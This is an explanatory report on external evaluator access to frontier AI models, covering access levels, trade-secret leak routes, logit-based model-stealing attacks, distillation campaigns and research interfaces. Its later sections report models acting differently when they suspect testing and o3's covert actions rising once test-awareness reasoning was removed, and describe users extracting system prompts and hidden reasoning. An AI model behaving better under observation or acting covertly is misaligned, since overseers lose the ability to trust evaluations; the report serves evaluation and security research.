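# Giving outside researchers access to AI systems without exposing trade secrets

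## What do outside researchers ask to see, and why do AI companies refuse?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models mostly sell access to them. Customers send requests and read the replies, while the model weights, the numbers learned in training, stay on the company's servers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and software to run them could use the model without the company. Governments and customers who want to know whether such a model is dangerous must therefore rely on the company's word or on an external evaluator, a person or organization outside the company that tests its models or examines its safety practices. External evaluators include university groups, nonprofits, government institutes and paid auditors.

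How much evaluators may see has been in dispute for years. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) called that claim unsubstantiated. By late 2026, companies had moved from refusing access outright to negotiating its terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments involving four outside organisations. But according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies had also sought significant control over what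 evaluators could publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets.

### The kinds of access

Black-box access lets researchers only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. It suits questions about what a finished system does, such as whether a hiring tool scores women below men with the same qualifications. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, gives unlawful discrimination as a case where inputs and outputs may be enough. Someone has to query the model on sale, because documents cannot settle such a question. The same training data or procedure can produce many models that behave differently, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

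Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as token probabilities or the unedited reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) With it an evaluator can ask how likely a model is to give a dangerous answer too rare to turn up in testing. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next. An evaluator who can read those figures multiplies them along the dangerous answer:

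P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the product is one in a million, ten thousand black-box trials would have only about a 1% chance of producing that answer at least once. This figure is for one exact wording, so it understates the chance of getting the same content in any wording.

White-box access is full access to a model's weights, architecture and internal computations. Casper and colleagues illustrate its use with sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the user. A black-box tester can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the replies, but even if many trials show no difference, the next one might. An evaluator with white-box access can train a simple classifier to predict the user's declared politics from the model's internal activity. If no classifier can do this, the model probably holds no information about the user's politics that it could use to pander. This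 is stronger evidence than similar replies, but it isn't proof, because the methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect. White-box access also lets evaluators calculate which change to an input will push the model hardest towards failure, and retrain the model to see whether a suppressed ability comes back.

None of these analyses requires the evaluator to have a copy of the weights. De facto white-box access lets evaluators run the analyses through an interface without being able to copy the weights. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to make that copy. Some evaluators do want a copy so that they can protect their own test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how running a test on the developer's machines can expose the questions.

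Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds a model: training data, code, documents, internal test results and staff. Researchers cannot learn from the model alone how well a company's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure that scores it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot on this question. Such access might also have caught an earlier problem at Facebook. Around 2017 the company's ranking formula gave an emotional "reaction" five times the weight of a "like", which amplified angry posts and misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify the choice or drop it.

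### Three proposed levels

Signatories of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not spell out what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to clarify the term, each including everything in the level before it.

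| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, including versions from different points in training and versions without refusal training; raw reasoning text; safety filters switched on or off | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, list of safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
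| AL2 | Adds token probabilities, retraining on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, filter responses | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full access to internal computations and filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that hang on the result |

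The line between black-box and grey-box access is a matter of convention. Charnock and colleagues put raw reasoning text in AL1, while other writers count it as a grey-box signal. Charnock and colleagues match the levels to the code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative", and they judge AL2 to be clearly within reach. Access in practice was well short of that. External evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and another with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and as far as Charnock and colleagues could tell from public information, no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

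Evaluators have since asked for more than better access to the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI partly met this request in a pilot in February and March 2026, when they gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning text, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own senior staff who do similar work.

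Cen and Alur, by contrast, consider access to the whole training process often unnecessary. They treat black-box access as the minimum and accept that it leaves some things hidden, such as what the developers intended. They compare AI systems to cars, which a black-box auditor can crash-test and an auditor with the weights can also inspect part by part. Regulators who must check many products against one rule need a procedure that, like a crash test, works on any make. The disagreement is largely about purpose, because checking a known rule across a whole industry is a different job from searching one powerful model for a failure that nobody has yet described.

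### What companies guard, and how it escapes

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Publishing the information therefore ends its trade secret status, but a company can show it to an evaluator under a promise of confidentiality and still keep that status.

AI companies guard their weights most closely. They also guard the architecture (the design of the network), training methods, training data, figures for computing power, and unreleased results. Anthropic names "compute or training information" as commercially sensitive. Cen and Alur call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial product, because it sets out how to make one. Competition has made companies more restrictive about data and architecture, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems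 in the Wild* (2026), though some developers publish part of both.

AI companies also withhold information that is not a trade secret. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists labour practices and environmental costs among the items that are sparsely reported. Casper and colleagues add that deep access could expose weak performance or careless risk management, damaging the company's reputation and perhaps making it legally liable. When a company cites trade secrets to refuse access, outsiders cannot easily tell whether that is its actual motive.

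Real secrets can escape in four ways.

- **Someone copies the weights.** The evaluator need not be the thief. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list cases in which an attacker tricks an evaluator out of a password, or a government's hackers break into the evaluator's systems.
- **Someone reconstructs the model, or part of it, from its answers.** Token probabilities can give away its size and some of its architecture. Casper and colleagues note that keeping the weights in is neither necessary nor sufficient here: a small subset of them reveals little, while certain products of weights and internal signals might let an outsider work out the rest.
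- **A person carries know-how to a rival.** This is tacit knowledge, which sits in memory and which nobody can hand back. An evaluator who reviews several companies could pass it on without meaning to. Reuters reports that the precautions under discussion include company staff who watch embedded teams at work and a ban on serving two companies at once.
- **A published report reveals it.** The information a company most wants to protect can be the same information a reader needs to judge the risk. According to a person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies, that overlap leads to arguments and to redactions, the removal of information from a report before publication.

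### The case for refusal

A leading model can take years of work and billions of dollars to build, and one leak can give a competitor the resulting advantage. The loss is permanent because the company can't recall copied files or make a rival's engineers forget a training method. Cen and Alur write that stronger access brings an auditor closer to "being able to reproduce the AI system from scratch."

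Stolen weights also endanger people with no stake in the company. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Casper and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid those safeguards. A thief who runs the model on private machines also avoids the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans. Criminals would also want the things evaluators most want, such as versions without refusal training and records of successful attacks on the filters.

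Each additional evaluator, account and laptop also creates another way for trade secrets to leak. The company would bear most of the commercial loss from a leak, while the public gets much of the benefit of a thorough audit. A company could accept the limits of black-box testing described above and still decide that deeper access isn't worth a small chance of an irreversible loss.

### The argument from layered controls

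Casper and colleagues reply that the size of the risk depends on how a company gives access. Layered access controls are technical, physical and legal measures used together, so that one failure does not expose the secret. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. White-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than black-box access alone.
2. Such access raises the risk of leaks, which can harm the developer and, through misuse, the public.
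3. Technical controls can let evaluators analyse a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.
4. Physical controls can cover work that needs unrestricted access, by bringing evaluators to a secure site, as nuclear inspectors already visit the plants they inspect.
5. Legal controls, including confidentiality clauses, terms of engagement and rules on conflicts of interest, already restrain financial auditors who see sensitive records.
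6. Developers already live with the risk that their own employees pose. Employees may even be the greater risk for tacit knowledge, because rival developers regularly try to recruit them.
7. The three layers together can therefore bring the risk of leaks down to a level comparable to that of existing practices, and deeper audits are feasible.

The conclusion is that the risk of a leak is similar in size to familiar risks, not that nothing will leak. It rests on precedent and reasoning, because in 2024 there was no record of deep outside audits of closed AI models from which to count leaks. Premise 3 was partly a forecast; Casper and colleagues describe designing an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once as an open research problem.

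They also raise a doubt about their own case. Companies could ask visiting auditors to sign the same confidentiality agreements as staff, but they write that it is unclear whether companies could get auditors to comply as reliably as employees without outside legal structures. Better drafting alone would not solve this, because a company holds its staff partly through salary, shares and the prospect of promotion, and an evaluator with such ties would not be independent. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. If the company cannot supply the incentive to comply, someone else must, such as a regulator or a professional body with the power to punish breaches.

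Tlaie and Farrell restated the layered argument in 2025 and ranked the layers. They considered on-site work the most comprehensive safeguard, because the company keeps full control over access to the weights and training data. Legal measures add further protection, provided they do not weaken whistleblower protections. But they called on-site evaluation "currently unfeasible" as a general system, since AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. These obstacles apply mainly to compulsory inspections across borders. Tlaie and Farrell expected voluntary visits to come sooner, and OpenAI's assessments of November 2026 are of that kind.

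Academics have since widely accepted the general claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a solid consensus that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can provide that access. It also notes a gap between what is possible and what companies have put in place.

Any arrangement for access has to protect the company's secrets and still let researchers find and publish what matters. A company can achieve one at the expense of the other. If it lets evaluators run only tests it has approved, and edits their report, it may lose no secrets but leave a dangerous flaw undiscovered or unpublished. A frank report may establish the flaw but also reveal a training method to a rival. Both outcomes are hard to judge from outside, because know-how that people carry away in their heads seldom leaves a trace, and readers of a published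 report cannot see what the evaluators had no chance to look for.

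## How much does releasing a model already give away?

People who favour deeper access often argue that a few more researchers would add little risk of leaks, because millions of customers, surely including competitors, already question the model every day. This is a claim about marginal exposure, meaning whatever an evaluator would learn that outsiders can't already look up or work out. How small that is depends on the form of the release. A company can sell answers through a chat product or an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests), or it can post the weights for anyone to download. It can also publish something by mistake.

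### What answers reveal about structure

A chat window shows only text, but many APIs used to return numbers as well. In March 2024, two research teams reported that those numbers revealed part of the model's design.

By the time a language model chooses a token, it has condensed its work on the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector. The length of that list is the hidden size, or width. Companies keep it confidential because it is a good clue to the size of the whole model. The last layer multiplies the hidden vector h by a fixed matrix W to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary:

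z = W h

W is part of the weights, so it stays the same while the hidden vector changes with every prompt. The vocabulary also has many more tokens than the hidden vector has entries (32,000 against 4,096 in one of Meta's early LLaMA models), so the scores can't all vary independently.

A vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden size of two are enough to see the consequence. Let the rows of W, one for each token, be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). A prompt with hidden vector (h₁, h₂) then produces the scores h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. Three prompts might give:

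| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |
| C | (3, −1) | (3, −1, 2, 4) |

An outsider sees only the right-hand column, but can notice that C's scores are twice A's minus B's. The scores for every later answer will also be a mixture of A's and B's. In linear algebra terms, the table of scores has rank two no matter how many rows are added, and that rank equals the hidden size.

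The outsider also gets close to W. The scores for A and B, placed side by side as columns, equal W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix that the outsider doesn't know. Asking more questions won't reveal that matrix, because a model with a different W, and hidden vectors changed to compensate, could give exactly the same scores.

Real APIs returned less information than this. They gave the logarithms of probabilities instead of raw scores, which hardly mattered, since the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores. They also gave them only for the few most likely tokens. But customers could add a bias to any token's score, a feature meant for steering the output. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token, and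 then subtracted it from the results. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one complete set of scores takes 25,000 requests, and the number of sets must exceed the model's hidden size. On an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the measured rank rose with each new prompt and stopped at almost exactly 2,048.

Carlini and colleagues then attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that every hidden size they found was correct.

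| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

At OpenAI's request, one research team withheld the embedding sizes of two gpt-3.5-turbo models. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), which reported very similar work done at the same time, estimated the size for gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000. Withholding the number could not keep it secret because any customer could calculate it.

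The attack recovered only one layer. In the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, the largest LLaMA model that Carlini and colleagues tested, the same layer is a matrix of 8,192 × 32,000 entries, about 0.4% of the model's weights. They saw no obvious way to reach the layers below and no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Possible fixes included removing the bias feature, forbidding customers to combine it with log-probabilities, and adding noise to the scores.

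Such fixes make outside scrutiny harder. Finlayson and colleagues had found that the pattern in the scores works as a signature that customers can use to check which model a provider is running and to detect unannounced updates. They suggested that providers might leave the pattern exposed for that reason.

By 2026 most commercial APIs gave at most the log-probability of the one token that the model had actually produced, and no longer accepted a bias. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, found a way around both restrictions. They send strange strings of characters, which leave a model so unsure that its next token could be almost anything, and repeat each prompt up to a million times. Eventually the same tokens have turned up under enough different prompts to fill in a table, and the table's rank gives an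 estimate of the hidden size. To find the number of layers they use a clock. On very long prompts the delay before the first token grows roughly in proportion to

layers × hidden size × (prompt length)²

so anyone who knows the hidden size can estimate the layers from the delay.

Ellis and colleagues tested their method on 32 open models. Their estimates of hidden size were off by 23% on average and exactly right in four cases. For models with more than three billion weights, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about half. A typical attack uses about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, whereas a more precise answer cost a few hundred dollars in 2024. They did not test the method on any commercial model or on any model with more than 30 billion weights.

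*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses another method to estimate a model's size, based on its answers to 1,400 questions about obscure facts, such as the year someone founded an organisation. A model can't deduce such facts from other knowledge, so it must store them, and a larger model has room for more. The paper calibrates its estimates on open models of known size. A company can't block this method by hiding scores, because it needs only text and looks like ordinary use.

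*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the 2024 work one layer down, but it detects only a bottleneck in the model's dimensions there, which is far from a copy of the layer. Outsiders in 2026 can therefore estimate a closed model's size, but none of these methods lets them rebuild the model.

### Copying behaviour through ordinary accounts

A rival may not need to rebuild a model, because it can train its own model on the original's answers. This is called distillation, and it can pass on some of the original's abilities without anyone copying its weights. Hiding token probabilities offers limited protection against it. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) measures how much an API conceals by showing only the top few tokens. If the API reports true probabilities and the visible ones add up to 97%, the outsider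 is uncertain only about how the remaining 3% is divided among the other tokens. The paper assesses copied skills separately, because matching the probabilities more closely doesn't always make the new model more capable.

AI companies routinely distill their own models into cheaper versions. In 2026 American companies accused Chinese rivals of distilling American models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It reported more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

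In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported a bigger case. Anthropic had told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. That is only about 1,150 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might also reach. Distillers also reached Anthropic's strongest models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and the only case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models was distillation.

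The US government backed the companies in September. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

These figures count requests, not how much ability the student models gained, and they come from the companies that made the accusations and from their government. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, although both came out later that year. When OpenAI linked another campaign to people associated with Moonshot, Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence. In China, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of an industry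 research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. But the dispute is mostly about who did it and whether it was wrong, and neither side doubts that someone with enough accounts can train a model on another company's answers.

OpenAI's case concerned its models' raw reasoning text. Customers are supposed to see only a summary of that text. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated conversations so that the model reproduced its protected reasoning. They did not break any encryption or enter a database.

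OpenAI later tested how much that reasoning helps someone copy a model. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's findings, describes an experiment that trained two copies of the same student model, one on the teacher's raw reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers that customers get. The copy trained on raw reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests.

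This result weakens the claim that evaluators would see little that is new. Charnock and colleagues put raw reasoning text in the lowest of their three proposed levels of access, and METR received such text in its early 2026 pilot. So even fairly modest access can include material that the company withholds from every customer and that a rival could use.

Companies are also reducing what outsiders can extract from their models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), attempts to extract the reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies tested their own defences,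 and attackers will adapt. If the improvement lasts, the same evaluator access will add more to a company's exposure than it did before, because everyone else can see less.

### Downloadable weights and accidental publication

Once a model's weights can be downloaded, almost nothing about the model itself is left to protect. Evaluators don't need permission to look inside it, because anyone can read off the hidden size and the number of layers, run any white-box analysis, or retrain the model. Ellis and colleagues tested their method on open models because they could check each estimate against the true figure.

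Meta's first LLaMA models show how a limited release can become a public one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. The leak is a reason against giving researchers their own copies, but it has little bearing on access that keeps the weights on the company's servers.

Even a full set of weights does not include the training data or a record of how the model was trained. A model sometimes reproduces a passage it memorised in training, which proves that the passage was in the data, but not how much of the data was computer code, what the developer filtered out, or which methods the developer tried and abandoned. Most companies that release weights release only the weights, but a few developers publish more. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, also releases the data, code and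 intermediate versions of its OLMo models.

Accidental leaks tend to expose what is built around a model rather than the model itself. In March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in a software package that anyone could download. Developers copied it within hours, and Anthropic sent copyright notices to get copies removed. The package did not contain the model, but competitors could use it to study how the company connects its model to tools and files.

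System prompts, the instructions a company places before each conversation, leak even more easily. Users get the model to repeat them, though the text may be incomplete or partly invented. Anthropic publishes the main prompts for its chat products. A company whose system prompt has already leaked has little reason to withhold the real one from an evaluator, who would otherwise have to guess which parts of the leaked version are right.

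### What release leaves hidden

Companies choose how much to disclose about how they make their models, and they usually disclose little. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), grades them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose this much, at least if it isn't competing to build the most capable model.

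OpenAI earned a point on only one of the first 29 indicators in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which cover training data and computing power. The point was for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can keep it out. OpenAI did not disclose the size of its training data, the languages and subjects in it, how long the final training run took, or the computing power that run used, which the index requested to only one significant figure. OpenAI did say that its data included public internet material and information from partners, users and human trainers, but the graders found this too unclear for a point.

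| Information | After release through a chat product or API | After release of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Open to anyone; rivals can partly copy it | Open to anyone |
| Hidden size, depth, total size | Rough estimates, some of them expensive | Exact |
| Weights | Hidden, apart from the single layer recovered in 2024 | Public |
| Raw reasoning text | Hidden where the company shows only summaries | Visible |
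| Training methods and data mixture | Hidden | Hidden unless the developer publishes them |
| Versions from earlier in training, unreleased models | Hidden | Hidden unless the developer publishes them |
| Internal test results | Only what the company chooses to publish | Only what the company chooses to publish |

The lower rows include much of what evaluators now ask for. Casper and colleagues give an example of why. An auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group of people supplied the training examples knows which social biases to look for. Someone with only the finished model, even with all its weights, would have to guess.

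### What the law makes of published information

American law protects a trade secret only as long as competitors do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, reverse engineering is not an improper means. The European Union's directive on trade secrets likewise lets people study and test a product on the market, unless they are under a valid duty not to. A developer that posts its weights publicly therefore has no trade secret in them, although copyright and the licence may still restrict what people do with the copies.

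The cost of extracting a model's details has some legal relevance because one test of a trade secret is whether outsiders can readily discover it. OpenAI would have struggled to call the hidden size of its ada model a secret when a customer could find it for a dollar. A company would have a much stronger claim to secrecy for a figure that costs $400,000 to estimate, with an average error of 23%.

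AI companies' terms of use commonly forbid reverse engineering and training competing models. In February Anthropic described the distillation campaigns as violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions. But a contract binds only the people who accepted it, not a stranger who later reads the result in a published paper. The American statute also counts misrepresentation as an improper means, which could matter if someone opened thousands of accounts under false names. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that a rival that used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website might have misappropriated the database behind them, even though anyone could see each quote. It is unclear whether a court would treat a model's abilities like that database.

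Publication ends secrecy only for the information it makes known. Selling access to a model doesn't make its training data public, and an unusual combination of familiar methods can still be a valid trade secret. An accidental disclosure may not end secrecy either, if few people saw the material and the owner acted quickly. But once information is generally known, secure rooms, restricted interfaces and confidentiality agreements can't make it secret again. Applying them to public facts may also stop an evaluator from publishing something readers could find elsewhere.

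### Where the argument holds

There is a strong argument that giving evaluators black-box access to a released model reveals little that the release hasn't already. An evaluator who sends ordinary requests learns what any paying customer could learn, and one more account makes little difference to a company that faces thousands of fake ones. The argument is even stronger for a model with downloadable weights, because anyone can already get a copy.

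Early access gives away only a little more than release does. A model's behaviour stops being secret on launch day, so an evaluator who tests the finished model four weeks earlier has to keep its behaviour confidential only for those four weeks.

Grey-box access to a closed model is harder to judge. Giving an evaluator log-probabilities and a bias feature would make the 2024 attack possible again at roughly 2024 prices, but the company would risk only the hidden size and one layer. Sharing raw reasoning text could do more harm, and how much an evaluator could extract depends on the limits of the research interface. Handing over information can also be harmful even if a rival could work it out, because a rival that got the exact hidden size from an evaluator would save the cost of a long and inaccurate attack.

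The argument fails for unreleased models and training records, because a company's releases expose almost nothing about them. Customers can't query the internal models that METR examined in early 2026, and Apollo Research wants evaluators to look at risks that arise inside the company long before a launch. An evaluator who passed on an unpublished training method would give a competitor something it could not have learned through any number of customer accounts.

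## Can researchers study a model without being able to copy it?

Releasing a model exposes some of its secrets, so a company that wants outside scrutiny while protecting them needs another way to provide access. The most direct way is to keep the model on the company's servers and let researchers send instructions to run on it. The servers carry out the instructions on the real model and send back only the results. An interface like this can provide de facto white-box access. The instructions it accepts and the results it returns determine how much researchers can discover and how well the company's secrets are protected.

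### One request, step by step

A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave better in tests than in ordinary use, so a researcher may want to check for this ability. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's findings on its Mythos Preview model. In 0.8% of cases, the model wrote that it might be in a test, but an analysis of its internal activity found unspoken signs of this awareness in 6.5%. A researcher who could only read the model's text would have missed most of these cases.

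One tool for this job is a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Each token has a list of activations h at each layer, as long as the model's hidden size. The probe multiplies them by its own weights w, adds a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

If h is (2, 1), w is (1, −1) and b is 0, the sum is 1 and p is about 73%. Training leaves the model's own weights unchanged and adjusts w and b until p is high for prompts that look like tests and low for the others.

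The request might run like this:

1. The researcher submits 2,000 prompts, half of them test-like, with a label for each. The request also names the layer to read, the type of classifier and the results wanted.
2. The company's software checks the request and refuses any operation or layer that is off limits.
3. The servers run the model on the prompts, while small pieces of code called hooks copy out the activations at the chosen layer.
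4. The servers train the probe on 1,600 of the prompts and test it on the other 400.
5. The software checks what is about to leave, which is the export control on results, and sends the researcher whatever passes.

*NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a working system of this kind for models with public weights. The NNsight software converts a researcher's Python code into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, a shared computing service. The service splits a large model across several processors and sends each processor the whole graph. It returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

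Researchers can safely decide what to save when a model's weights are public. A company that keeps its weights secret would have to decide for them, and the same request could return very different data. The sizes below assume a hidden size of 8,192 and two bytes per number.

| What comes back | Size | What it gives away about the model |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's accuracy | A few bytes | Almost nothing |
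| The probe's score for each of the 400 test prompts | Under 1 kilobyte | Very little |
| The probe's weights | 16 kilobytes | The exact hidden size |
| Activations for the last token of all 2,000 prompts | 33 megabytes | The exact hidden size, and material for reconstructing weights |
| Activations for every token, at 500 tokens a prompt | 16 gigabytes | The same, in much greater quantity |

The researcher doesn't need the lower rows to train a probe, as Bucknall and Trager (2023) pointed out in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. But the researcher does need more than the probe's overall accuracy. A probe that is right 95% of the time may have learned only that test prompts are longer or formatted differently, and the researcher can't find that out without seeing which prompts it gets wrong. Releasing the probe's score on each prompt is almost as safe as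 releasing only its accuracy, and far more useful.

### Research interfaces

Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what such an interface should offer. Forty-four of the papers were about alignment (making models behave as intended) or interpretability (explaining how they work inside). None of these relied on an API alone; the researchers used models built by their own organisations or models with public weights. Company researchers wrote 37 of the 66 papers and used only in-house models in 26 of them, compared with one of the 18 academic papers.

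Seven interviewees, all academics, told Bucknall and Trager that access often decided which projects they took on. Eight interviewees complained about missing information. In one case from the literature, an author attributed a model's behaviour to its training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never had that training. One line of documentation would have prevented this mistake, whereas access to every activation in the network might not have.

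Their recommended research API would provide:

- information about the model, its size and its training data;
- scores for candidate tokens, and control over how the model picks among them;
- old versions that stay available, so that others can repeat an experiment;
- fine-tuning, meaning further training on the researcher's examples;
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

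Reading activations was not on this core list, but Bucknall and Trager expected it to become important if interpretability methods matured. By May 2026 Apollo Research listed it as a minimum requirement, along with raw reasoning text, fine-tuning and versions of the model with weaker safeguards. Apollo also asked for steering, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model runs. Anthropic had already found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased when it used steering to suppress its models' sense of being tested.

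Some of the access evaluators want is technically simple. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to remove passages in which it speculated about being in a test. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The researchers needed only an interface that let them change the reasoning and have the model continue from there, not access to the model's activations.

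A research interface with all these features would let researchers use probes, steer the model and search for inputs that make it fail. They couldn't run any analysis the interface's builders hadn't provided for, and they would learn little about how the company made the model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) calls for examining versions of the model from during training, the reward signals that shaped them, and the developer's response to warning signs. An interface to the finished model would provide none of these.

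### Fine-tuning interfaces

Companies already sell one kind of deeper access, called fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5. A customer uploads examples, OpenAI's servers train a version of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to the new version without receiving its weights. An evaluator can use such a service to look for suppressed abilities. More flexible services would let the evaluator define what the training rewards or penalises.

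Fine-tuning alone doesn't show where in the network an ability sits, or whether the model can do something that the new examples didn't bring out. A negative result is also hard to interpret, because developers may spend weeks or months finding good settings for fine-tuning, as Casper and colleagues note. If an evaluator tries to revive a dangerous ability and fails, the ability may be absent, or the settings may have been poor. The company could settle the matter by sharing its own settings, but that would reveal part of its training know-how, even if the interface protects the weights perfectly.

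Fine-tuning services could also return some internal signals. Readers of *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, an online post about one such service, disagreed about how much this would help. One thought that hooks for activations would add a lot of complexity and might serve only a small part of the research. Another argued that most interpretability work on leading models would be possible if researchers could save and add to the residual stream, the running list of activations that passes from layer to layer, even at a single layer. Neither based their estimate on a count of studies. The probe in the example above needs only single-layer access to the residual stream, but tracing which part of a layer produced a signal requires more.

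### Tests written on a mock model

A fixed set of functions lets researchers answer only the questions its designers foresaw. If every researcher asks something different, the company has to keep hiring engineers to extend it. *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, from the privacy software nonprofit OpenMined, proposed a flexible query interface instead. The company puts the real model and data on a server and gives the researcher mock versions with the same structure but no real content. The researcher writes and debugs a test on the mock versions, then submits the code. If the company approves the code, its server runs it on the real versions and releases the answer.

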